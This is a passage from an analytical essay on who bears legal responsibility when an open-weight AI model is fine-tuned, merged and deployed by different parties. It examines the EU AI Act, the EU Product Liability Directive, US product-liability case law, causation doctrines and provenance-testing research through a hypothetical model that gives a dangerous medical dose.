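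The test is weak because the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research on ways to improve models after training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable and stay far below the one-third threshold.

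A modifier who cannot find out or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model uses a fixed figure instead. The figure depends on whether the original carries "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

| The original model | Fallback threshold for the modifier |
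|---|---|
| Has systemic risk | A third of 10^25, about 3.3×10^24 operations |
| Any other general-purpose model | A third of 10^23, about 3.3×10^22 operations |

Alder's model falls just under 10^25 operations, so the lower figure would normally apply. That figure is one-ninetieth of the real threshold. Someone who used 10^23 operations to alter the model would be over the threshold if Alder kept its total secret, but far below it if Alder published the number. Bo's alteration is below the threshold in both cases.

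When someone merges models by combining their weights, the European Commission counts the computing used to train all of them towards the merged model's total, which it uses to decide whether the model has systemic risk. The Commission's wording does not settle whether training that the models share must be counted more than once. Bo's and Dev's versions, which Cleo merged, both contain Alder's training. If Cleo had to count that training twice, the total would be 1.8×10^25, and the law would presume the merged model to be among the most advanced in the world, even though merging took only a few minutes on a laptop. Counting it once gives about 9×10^24, which is surely the sensible reading, since Alder trained the model only once.

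Crossing the one-third threshold usually brings only modest duties. The new provider has to document only the modification, not the whole model. Every provider must have a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, but here they need only cover the data used for the modification. A provider who releases the model under a genuinely free licence and makes no money from it is also excused from the technical documentation. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires companies with many users to get separate permission, doesn't qualify. None of these duties would require anyone to test the model by asking it about a dose.

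The duties are much heavier if the modified model has systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Alder's model is so close to the systemic-risk threshold that anyone who added 3×10^24 operations would bring the total to 1.2×10^25 and take on the heavier duties.

For joint projects, the Commission usually treats the consortium's coordinator as the provider, though the provider may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. This works for a team with a leader, but Alder's release chain has no leader. Although Cleo chose the two parents of the merged model, she never asked Bo or Dev to make anything.

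Fenn changed no weights, but it may have put its own name on the model. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats a company that brands an app after modest fine-tuning as the provider of the AI system but not of the model inside it. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company that calls a model "PromptCompany-GPT" is trading on its own reputation and should answer as the model's provider, but that an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" would not have that effect. Fenn's customers can see the name but not the weights, which is a reason to let responsibility depend on the name, odd as that seems. Hacker and Holweg also point out that a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts a general system to a use that the Act classes as high-risk. Fenn's app could be high-risk if the law treats it as a medical device.

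If no modifier crosses the threshold, someone still has to keep the modified model's paperwork accurate. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving this to the original provider, and recommends contracts that require modifiers to report their changes. Such contracts may suit a company with paying licensees, but Alder has never heard of Bo. Orrick also warns that these terms could make an open model lose its exemptions. Hacker and Holweg think it makes no sense to give the original provider duties over changes it doesn't know about. In their example, an organization fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech, and nobody would have to assess the result if only the original provider had duties.

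The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to injured people. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. CADE also reports that the office's newer guidance takes into account who has operational control over the resulting system, as well as how much someone modified the model. That could matter for a firm like Fenn, which controls its app completely and changed no weights.

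The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the package delayed some requirements, simplified others for smaller organizations and extended the restrictions on non-consensual intimate deepfakes. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. Someone who tunes an image model to make sexual pictures of real people uses far too little computing to become the model's provider, but the deepfake restrictions still matter for that person because they don't depend on the amount of computing used.

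The one-third test is in the Commission's guidelines, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of the computing threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raises or lowers the 10^25 threshold, the fallback figure for systemic-risk models will change too.

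### Whether small changes should add up

The guidelines do not specify whether several changes by the same modifier count together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case they do. Counting them together seems right for a single company, which could otherwise split a large retraining run into several small ones.

Adding up the work of strangers is harder to justify. Suppose three modifiers work one after another, and each uses 30% as much computing as had gone into the model they received. The final version has taken 2.2 times as much computing as Alder's original (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), yet no modifier has reached the one-third threshold. If the law added their work together, the first modifier would stay under the threshold at 30%, while the second would cross it at 69% and become a provider, mainly because of going second. Each modifier would also need to know how much computing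 everyone before them had used, but most models on Hugging Face do not list a parent model.

Adding up the computing used along Alder's chain makes no difference. If Dev used as much as Bo, they used about 2×10^20 operations between them, which is 1/15,000 of the threshold. The risk, however, did build up along the chain, when Cleo combined Bo's bluntness with Dev's medical training. To catch such cases, a regulator would have to compare the final model's behaviour with the original's, and then decide who should have noticed the difference. Cleo is the obvious candidate among the modifiers because she was the first to have both changes in one file.

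### The EU Product Liability Directive

The guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law. The EU has a separate law on compensation, Directive 2024/2853 on defective products, which covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It imposes product liability without requiring proof of carelessness. The 1985 directive it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one treats software, including AI systems, as a product however the customer receives it.

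Some releases in a chain can come before the new rules' starting date and others after it. If Alder published its model in November 2026 and Fenn launches its app in 2027, the old rules apply to a claim about Alder's release and the new ones to a claim about the app.

Fenn might argue that information is not a product, as in the American case about the mushroom encyclopedia. The directive's preamble also states this. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim over an Austrian newspaper's health column, which had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have been minutes. The court treated the advice as separate from the printed newspaper. It is much harder to separate the advice from Fenn's software, because the software's function is to produce advice.

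Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. If product safety law defines a substantial modification for that kind of product, its definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
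- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

Neither condition depends on compute, so Bo's fine-tune could meet both even though it took far less than a third of the compute used in Alder's training.

The first condition could have a perverse effect on open-weight models. If Alder is careful, it would write in its risk assessment that people are going to make the model blunter. Alder would then have foreseen Bo's change, so Bo may not count as a manufacturer. Bo would be more likely to count as one if Alder had been careless and foreseen nothing. Courts could reduce this effect by asking whether Alder foresaw the particular change and its dangers, not just that people fine-tune models.

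The word "control" raises a similar difficulty. The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorizes it or consents to it. Alder's licence allows anyone to modify the model, so a claimant could argue that Alder authorized everything Bo, Cleo and Erin did and remains responsible for faults they introduced. A judge might reply that this stretches the meaning of "control", because Alder did not know about the changes and could not have stopped them. But the directive's wording leaves room for the claimant's argument.

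A modifier who becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2) does not replace the original one. Alder can still avoid liability under Article 11 if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it put the model on the market. A modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This could protect someone who fitted new seats to a minibus whose old brakes were defective. The defence is hard to apply to a model, because fine-tuning can change every weight and nobody can point to the part that contains the dose.

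Bo, Dev, Cleo and Erin are probably outside the directive for a different reason if they are hobbyists. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and uploading such software to a public repository is not commercial in itself. The supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price, or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The directive may cover Alder if the free release serves its business. It is unclear whether weights alone count as open-source software, which the preamble describes as software whose source code is openly shared.

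The user could still claim against Fenn as the app's manufacturer, even if Cleo's merge caused the whole problem. When a firm builds non-commercial open-source software into a product and sells it, the firm is liable for defects in that software, and the volunteers who wrote it are not. The directive excludes purely financial loss, so the $1 million loss would have to result from physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, or damage to property or data.

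### Other tests for modifiers

Hacker and Holweg would keep a computing threshold but combine it with "consequence scanning", a review of whether the modification introduces a risk or makes one worse. They borrow an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis. The modifier lists the ways a product could fail and rates each for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. Engineers often score each from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. Suppose a wrong dose scores 10 for severity and 6 for difficulty of detection. If the likelihood score rises from 1 in Alder's model to 5 in Cleo's, the result rises from 60 to 300. The scores are guesses, but Cleo would have learned what to test by making them.

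Hacker and Holweg also want the two EU laws to match, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. Businesses would then have one test to learn. But a modifier needs to know before publishing whether the AI Act applies, while a court considers the directive after someone has been hurt. By then, anyone reviewing the consequences will almost always find that the modification increased the risk.

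In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) objects to treating fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes how the model behaves, how risky it is and what it is suitable for. Whoever controlled those changes would be responsible for them. The modifier would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, answer for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable, disclose risks and keep records. This approach suits Bo, who controlled how blunt the model became. It is harder to apply to the merged model, where Bo, Dev and Cleo each controlled something different.

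Williams and colleagues compare three options for regulators: put duties on modifiers, make the first developer reduce the risks of modification, or rely on tort law and voluntary guidance. Duties on modifiers would let a regulator intervene directly, but would be expensive to enforce against thousands of people and could drive small companies out. Although duties on first developers would affect fewer companies, many possible measures, such as monitoring how customers modify a model, are impractical once the weights are public. Tort law needs no new regulator, but injured people may struggle to prove what went wrong.

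Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and duties on first developers, and watching whether modified models cause enough harm to justify more. So far, they have found surprisingly few verifiable examples of such harm, perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a modification. If regulators do go further, they suggest covering a modifier only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as an explicit warning from the first developer. Modifiers who meet this test would have to register, and show that the risk is acceptable or that they have dealt with it.

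| Test | Bo's blunter version | Cleo's merged version |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the original's computing | Not covered | Not covered |
| Computing plus a review of consequences | Depends on whether the review finds that lost warnings matter | Stronger case, because the merge brings bluntness and medical advice together |
| Capability reconfiguration | Covered, if the loss of useful warnings was foreseeable | Uncertain, because Cleo combined models without fine-tuning one |
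| Knowing change to safeguards, or reason to expect unacceptable risk | Covered if Alder's model is regulated and its medical cautions count as safeguards | Depends on what Cleo knew, including whether she saw a warning |

The knowledge-based test seems to fit the image model best, because the person who tuned it knew exactly what it was for. It is less reliable for accidents, because a modifier who never looks for a risk may have no reason to believe one exists. None of the four tests settles whether Alder is relieved of responsibility. Williams and colleagues explicitly want first developers to remain accountable for what others do to their models.

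### Altered machines in American law

American courts have dealt with the same problem in cases about factory machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a 17-year-old worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine. The manufacturer had fitted a gate to keep hands away from the moulds, but the worker's employer had cut a hole in it so that strings of beads could pass through. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the employer had substantially altered the machine by defeating a key safety feature. The court reasoned that a manufacturer does not have to design a machine that nobody can abuse, even if it could have foreseen the alteration.

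*Robinson* relieved the earlier maker of liability but did not make the employer a new maker. The employer sold beads, not machines, and an injured worker generally has to accept workers' compensation from an employer instead of suing it.

Alder would compare Bo's fine-tuning to the hole in the gate. But New York has an exception that could defeat this argument. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court allowed a claim over a forklift with a detachable overhead guard to continue because the manufacturer might have deliberately built the forklift for use without the guard. Alder published its weights so that people could change them, which the user would say makes the model more like the forklift. Alder would reply that nobody knows how to make a model's cautions permanent. Many other states are less protective of manufacturers than New York and ask whether the manufacturer could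 reasonably have foreseen the alteration, which Alder plainly could.

*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) limits *Robinson* in another way. Hobart sold a meat grinder in 1961 with a safety guard but no warning against removing it. The following year, it began putting warnings on new grinders because it had learned that many owners took the guards off. Decades later, Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old grocery worker, lost a hand and part of his forearm in the 1961 grinder, which no longer had its guard. The New York court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn even when *Robinson* protects it from liability for the design. A manufacturer may easily be able to warn people about an alteration it can foresee, even though it is virtually impossible to design a product that nobody can make more dangerous. A jury put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the grocery, and a second jury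 found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury.

*Liriano* is probably the most useful of these cases for Fenn's user, because it gives Alder a duty that later alterations do not cancel. It also shows how small the first developer's share might be. Unlike a warning attached to a grinder, a warning on Alder's download page does not follow the model when Bo publishes a new version on another page. Alder could put the warning in the licence and require anyone who passes the model on to include it, but Cleo and Erin might still leave it out.

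### Suppliers of parts and materials

Fenn built a product around the weights. American law addresses that step through the component-parts doctrine, set out in § 5 of the Restatement on product liability. Under the doctrine, a supplier of a part or raw material can be liable if what it supplied was defective, or if it played a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Both grounds came up in *Garcia*. A supplier of a sound part is not liable merely because it knew what the buyer was making.

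Litigation over jaw implants shows how much protection this gives. A small company, Vitek, made the implants with Teflon from DuPont. Many of them broke down and injured patients, who sued DuPont after Vitek went bankrupt. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996 because Teflon was safe for many other uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. If suppliers of general-purpose materials had to investigate every product made with those materials, they would need expertise in all of their customers' industries.

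Like Teflon, a general-purpose model has many uses, most of them harmless. But DuPont would have needed long and expensive studies to find out how an implant would wear, while Alder can cheaply ask its own model about medicines. People also ask such models about their health without any help from Fenn, so medical advice is hardly an unexpected use. A court could reasonably find the component itself defective if the original weights gave dangerous doses. If they gave safe ones, the doctrine strongly favours Alder, and the later alterations strengthen its case further.

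The doctrine would protect Cleo less if she supplied the merged model commercially. The model gave dangerous answers before Fenn built anything around it, so she could not easily argue that it was a sound part that somebody else misused.

In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court added a duty to warn, in some cases, about parts that others supply. The Navy had bought equipment such as pumps and turbines that needed asbestos insulation to work properly, and the manufacturers had often delivered it without the asbestos. The court held that under maritime law a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the part will probably make the whole dangerous, and it has no reason to think that users will realize this. Alder's model works without Bo's changes, so the rule would not help the user much even if other courts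 adopted it outside maritime law. The rule would fit better if Alder had published a raw model, trained only to continue text, that needed further training before anyone could use it as an assistant.

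## Proving which change caused the harm and dividing the loss

Suppose the user convinces a court that Alder should have warned people about blunter versions, and that Bo, Cleo and Fenn were careless too. In a civil case, the user must still show that this carelessness more likely than not led to the dangerous dose.

### But-for causes

An act is a but-for cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Almost everyone in the chain passes this test. Without Alder's model, for example, there would have been nothing to merge, and even whoever built Fenn's servers may pass. A negligence claim therefore needs a narrower link, which Ramakrishnan discusses as "tortious-aspect causation". The careless part of what someone did must itself be a but-for cause of the injury. If Alder's fault was skipping tests, the user has to show that testing would have led Alder to change the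 model, withhold it, or publish a warning that somebody would have acted on.

Bo's and Dev's versions may both be safe on their own. Suppose an expert puts the same 1,000 questions about medicines to each version and counts the dangerous doses:

| Version | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| Alder's original | 0 |
| Bo's version | 0 |
| Dev's version | 0 |
| Cleo's merge of Bo's and Dev's versions | 40 |
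| Dev's version merged with Alder's original instead of Bo's version | 0 |
| Bo's version merged with Alder's original instead of Dev's version | 0 |
| Erin's compressed copy of Cleo's merge | 40 |

Bo's change, Dev's change and Cleo's merge are all but-for causes, because the danger disappears if the expert removes any one of them. An injury can have many but-for causes, and none has to be enough on its own. Erin's compression does not seem to be a but-for cause, since the merged model was just as dangerous before it. Dev's change helped cause the harm, but Dev may not have been careless, because the medical model Dev published gave safe doses.

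In the opposite case, Bo's and Dev's versions each give the dangerous dose alone, and so does the merged model. Removing only one change would make no difference, so neither would be a but-for cause, and both modifiers could escape liability. Courts avoid this result by treating each act as a cause if it would have been enough to produce the harm by itself. The usual example is two fires that join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

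Public weights make this kind of evidence unusually easy to get. An expert can run the model again as often as necessary, whereas the machine in a factory accident may be wrecked. Generating a thousand answers would take about a thousandth of the computing that Bo used for fine-tuning.

Real results would be less clear-cut than those in the table. Suppose Dev's version gives 10 dangerous answers in 1,000 and the merged model gives 40. If the merged model repeats all of Dev's mistakes, the merge accounts for 30 of the 40, so the chance that it caused the user's dose is 75%. If Dev's version already gave 30, the chance would be only 25%, and a claim that Cleo's merge caused the injury would fail under the ordinary standard of proof, even though she increased the risk by a third. The expert could get stronger evidence by repeating the user's exact question, if Fenn kept a record of it.

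It is harder to find out what would have happened if Bo had been careful. A careful Bo might have published a blunter model that kept its warnings about medicines, but someone would have to train that model to test it. One training run may not be enough, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that reliably estimating a fine-tuned model's safety takes several rounds of training and testing.

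In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the effect of one stage of training without retraining the model. They record every training step, calculate how far that stage moved the weights, and trace how that shift carried through later steps to change the final output. They checked the estimates by retraining models without that stage. The estimates correlated well with the retraining results for a classifier of toxic comments (0.86 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and less well for one that sorted photographs of celebrities (0.55 to 0.84).

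The method's possible error grows exponentially with the amount of training after the stage, so it is least reliable for early work like Alder's. It also needs complete training records, which Bo may not have kept. Zhang and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the method works on large models.

### Superseding causes and indivisible harm

A superseding cause is a later event that relieves someone of responsibility for harm even though their earlier carelessness was a but-for cause of it. If a careless driver breaks someone's leg and a plane then crashes into the hospital, the driver is not liable for the plane crash. The modern Restatement instead limits liability to harm that came from the risks that made the conduct careless.

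Alder would argue that Bo, Cleo and Fenn made their own later decisions. But if Alder was careless, it was because strangers might make a blunt medical version and somebody might rely on it without testing. That is what happened, so the ordinary carelessness of Bo, Cleo and Fenn would probably not be a superseding cause. Alder would have a better argument if Fenn had tested the app, seen the dangerous doses and sold it anyway.

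Deliberate misuse does not automatically protect the first developer. Ramakrishnan cites a rule from the second Restatement that a later crime does not relieve a careless person of liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the reasons the conduct was careless. Suppose a developer publishes an image model without precautions, knowing that people will tune it to make sexual pictures of real people. If the developer owed the victims a duty of care, the tuner's intent alone would not excuse it.

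Harm is indivisible when there is no sensible way to say who caused which part of it. If one driver breaks a cyclist's arm and another later breaks the same cyclist's leg, a court can make each driver pay for the injury they caused. It cannot do that if both cars hit the cyclist at once and the cyclist dies. Liver damage from a single overdose is also indivisible. Damage from a month of overdoses might be divisible if Fenn's app had used a different model for the first two weeks and a doctor could separate the damage from each period. When the harm is indivisible, each but-for cause is a cause of all of it, and courts have to divide the damages some other way.

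### Tracing a file back to its authors

The expert can run the experiment above only after finding out which models went into Erin's file. If Erin named no parent and Cleo's page has disappeared, the evidence has to come from the weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models share an ancestor. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, which depends on the random numbers with which training began. Fine-tuning normally leaves that order alone. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the first unit matches the first, the second matches the second and so on, the models probably share an ancestor. Matches between unrelated models come in random order, so the test can give the exact probability that unrelated models would line up this well by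 chance. It worked on a model that had been fine-tuned on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in the original training.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues' second test lines the units up first, but its results are no longer exact probabilities. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) cancel out the order of the units by multiplying together the tables of weights on either side of them. They then subtract a pattern common to all trained models of this type and compare what is left.

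Related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. Llama 2's official chat version scored 0.995 against the original. Code Llama, which had much more further training, scored 0.336, and seven unrelated models all scored below 0.001. Models trained from fresh weights to imitate another model's answers scored about 0.002, so the method can tell copied weights from copied behaviour. But in a test on small networks, an attacker could lower a related model's score to the threshold for unrelated ones by giving up about 1.5% of the model's performance.

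These tests would help the user against Alder more than against Bo. They show only that two models are related, not which came first, and every model in this chain is related because they all descend from Alder's. To implicate Bo, the expert has to show that Erin's file contains changes from Bo's training. The most promising method is from Bin Adil and Aamir. A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted sum of its parents' weights, so the expert can take a sample of them and solve for the proportions. For one merge with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. If Erin's file is half Bo's version and half Dev's, a result like that would be strong evidence that it contains Bo's changes.

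Two other papers address the remaining gaps. *Witness Overlap* (2026) proposes a way to tell which model in a family is the parent and which was derived from it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that can identify several parents, or none if no candidate fits.

If Fenn keeps the file on its own servers, the user may only be able to ask the app questions until a court orders Fenn to hand the file over. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The test sends random prompts that could continue in many ways and counts how often the app's model and the suspected parent choose the same next token. It then checks whether they agree more often than the app's model does with unrelated models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead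 describes a test that looks for traces of the order of a developer's training text. That test is costly and needs the developer's own records, so Alder could use it more easily than the user.

| Test | What it needs | What the researchers tried it on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 210 pairs from 21 models | Found all 69 related pairs |
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | 97 pairs of small models | Separated related from unrelated perfectly |
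| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of weights | 15 public models, each against 8 possible parents | Named the right parent 13 times out of 13, with no false match in 107 comparisons |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers only | More than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights | 5–10% of claimed matches were wrong, and 10–20% of true ones were missing |

A perfect score on a small sample can be misleading. A method with a false-match rate of almost 3% would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes in 107 comparisons. That rate might be acceptable when the user already suspects Bo. But if an expert compared Erin's file with 100,000 models on Hugging Face, even a 1% rate would produce about 1,000 false matches. Thakur and Khoury warn that a score is not a legal determination, and recommend combining it with release records and human review. Even a perfect match would lead only to Bo's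 page, which gives a pseudonym.

### How alterations change safety

Tests on other models cannot prove what happened in this one, but they help a court judge which explanations are plausible.

Medical fine-tuning like Dev's often makes a model less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared two Qwen3 models with medical versions of them. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and the larger one's from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of the smaller model did worse than the original on every safety measure. For example, it gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases designed to reveal demographic bias, compared with 6 for the original, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. However, *Benchmarking the Safety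 of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models was consistently safer than the models it came from, while three were less safe.

Other fine-tuning gives mixed results too. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public derivatives of two small models, including some deliberately made less safe. On a 100-point safety scale, seven fine-tuned versions of a Llama model ranged from 14 points worse than the original to 6 points better, and four versions of a Qwen model from 13 points worse to 18 better. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of hundreds of models, found that fine-tuning on similar harmless data in different languages could lead to different safety results. The safety changes were largely independent of changes in general ability, so Bo could not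 have relied on an ordinary benchmark to show that the blunter model was safe.

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to Cleo's merge. The team fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to grade medical requests by how harmful they were, and another to refuse harmful requests. The first copy graded 77.0% of requests correctly. The team then merged the two copies in four standard ways. The merged models graded at most 12.9% of requests correctly, worse than guessing among the four grades. They still refused 81% to 85% of attempts to get round their safeguards, close to the second copy's 88%.

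The refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as the other training, so its effect dominated. The two sets of changes did not point in opposite directions. When the team trained both copies on the same amount of data, three of the methods still lost the grading ability. The fourth graded 20.0% correctly, but refused only 29.2% of the attempts.

This makes it plausible that Cleo's merge lost some of Dev's careful judgment about doses even though both parents worked. But Choudhary and colleagues used one small model and weighted both parents equally, and most of their merged models erred by refusing too much, which would not have hurt Fenn's user. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways none of their parents did, and that nobody can test every input.

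Some merges make a model safer, or at least no more dangerous than what is already public. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a way to restore safety lost in fine-tuning by merging only selected layers, and it worked on models fine-tuned to answer medical research questions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged finished assistants with the raw models they came from. The merged models were more likely than the assistants to produce toxic text, and about as likely as the raw models, but they contained no more knowledge about hazardous subjects. These findings would not help Cleo much, because her merge combined two people's new training.

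The measurements are better evidence of carelessness than of causation. They show that a modifier cannot assume a change is harmless, which supports the claim that Bo and Cleo should have tested their models. But because the effects vary so much, the measurements are weak evidence of which change produced this user's dose.

### What the records leave out

Licences and model cards (the descriptions that uploaders publish with their models) could show what each person knew and which warnings reached them, but much of this information gets lost.

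In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had no licence, the model had one in 88.8% of cases, so a clear label at the end of a chain is weak evidence of the rights at the start.

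The team also checked whether licences stayed the same along the chains where all three items had one. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Every type that imposed more obligations was kept less than 7% of the time. Machine-learning licences, which may prohibit uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making, were kept from model to application in 4.2% of cases. For example, 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on StarCoder, a model that writes code, did not keep the model's machine-learning licence.

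If Alder's licence had banned untested medical use, Fenn would probably not have seen the ban when it found Erin's file. This weakens a claim that the ban would have prevented the injury, but it may also show that whoever removed the ban was careless. The figures are only a rough guide to Alder's chain, because the study tracked licence labels on popular items and did not follow models from one modifier to the next. It also covered only models that declare their training data, which make up 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face.

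*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% included some safety information, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. The safety information was often only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of the tests or the failures the developer had seen. Few cards disclosed in any standard way which other models had shaped the model's behaviour, for example by generating its training data. More popular models did not have better documentation.

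Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that lists a model's ancestors, explains where its safety training came from and reports the results of specific tests. Such a card could shift responsibility between modifiers. If Bo had written that the blunter version omitted some warnings about medicines, Bo would look more careful and Cleo less so, because she would have read this before merging it with a medical model. But a policy behind a link may not bind anyone, since American courts are sceptical of online terms that people had no real notice of.

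### When the user cannot prove who caused the harm

Courts have sometimes helped claimants who could not identify the person responsible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards Charles Summers at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't show whose gun it had come from. California's highest court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable because neither could. Lawyers call this alternative liability.

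The rule does not fit the basic chain, because Bo, Dev and Cleo all contributed to the same answer. It would fit better if Fenn's app sent some questions to Erin's file and others to a model from a different uploader, and Fenn kept no record of which one answered the user. If both uploaders were careless, a court could require each to prove that their model did not cause the harm. But courts usually require the claimant to sue everyone who might have caused the harm. That was possible in *Summers*, where both hunters were in court, but it may not be possible when an uploader uses a pseudonym.

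*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved a much larger group of possible defendants. Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to prevent miscarriages, and some of the daughters born from these pregnancies developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and Judith Sindell did not know which of them had made the pills her mother took. The California court allowed her to sue companies that together accounted for a substantial share of the market. Under this rule, called market-share liability, any company that could not prove it hadn't made the pills would pay in proportion to its share.

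Market-share liability worked for DES because the companies used the same formula, so a company with 20% of sales had probably caused about 20% of the injuries. Over many lawsuits, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had done. Modified versions of a model are not interchangeable in this way. Suppose one version answers 900,000 questions about doses and gives 9 dangerous answers, while another answers 100,000 and gives 1,000. Under market-share liability, the first version's modifier would pay 90% of the losses even though that version gave less than 1% of the dangerous answers.

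Pennsylvania's highest court noticed the same problem in 1997, when it refused to apply market-share liability to lead paint, partly because different pigments were not equally toxic. Wisconsin's highest court, however, accepted a related approach to lead pigments in 2005. For models, a court could in principle weight each version's use by its measured rate of dangerous answers. But it would need good figures for use, and a download count doesn't show whether someone ran the model once or a million times. Market share would fit best if several people had uploaded identical copies of Erin's file, because each copy would be equally dangerous.

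The user may benefit more from judges' willingness to accept weaker proof of causation when carelessness is clear. The law professor Gabriel Weil favours strict liability partly because models are so opaque. He argues that even if a developer carelessly skipped tests, an injured person may be unable to show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have faced similar gaps in proof before and often let the jury decide on fairly weak evidence.

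*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) also involved an overdose. A naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, that is enough to support a finding that the carelessness caused it.

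Ramakrishnan gives other examples. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. The California court made the hotel prove that their absence had not caused the deaths. In 1962, a federal appeals court made a shipowner pay in full after the ship's captain failed to turn back for a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier, even though a search might not have saved him.

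This would help the user most against Fenn, which sold health advice without testing it. It might also work against Alder if the model had given dangerous doses in Alder's own tests and Alder had published it without a warning. It should help less if Alder had tested the model reasonably well but could have done slightly more.

Courts also use a "heeding presumption", which lets a jury assume that people would have followed a warning they received. This only partly helps the user with Alder's download page, because a warning there might never have reached Cleo, Erin or Fenn. Relaxing the proof required also risks affecting mainly the defendants the user can find, even if Bo was more careless.

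### Dividing the $1 million

Since the injury is indivisible, a court would normally divide the loss by fault. The jury compares how careless each person was and how closely that carelessness was connected to the harm. Suppose it reaches these shares:

| | Share of fault | Share of the loss | Can the user find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
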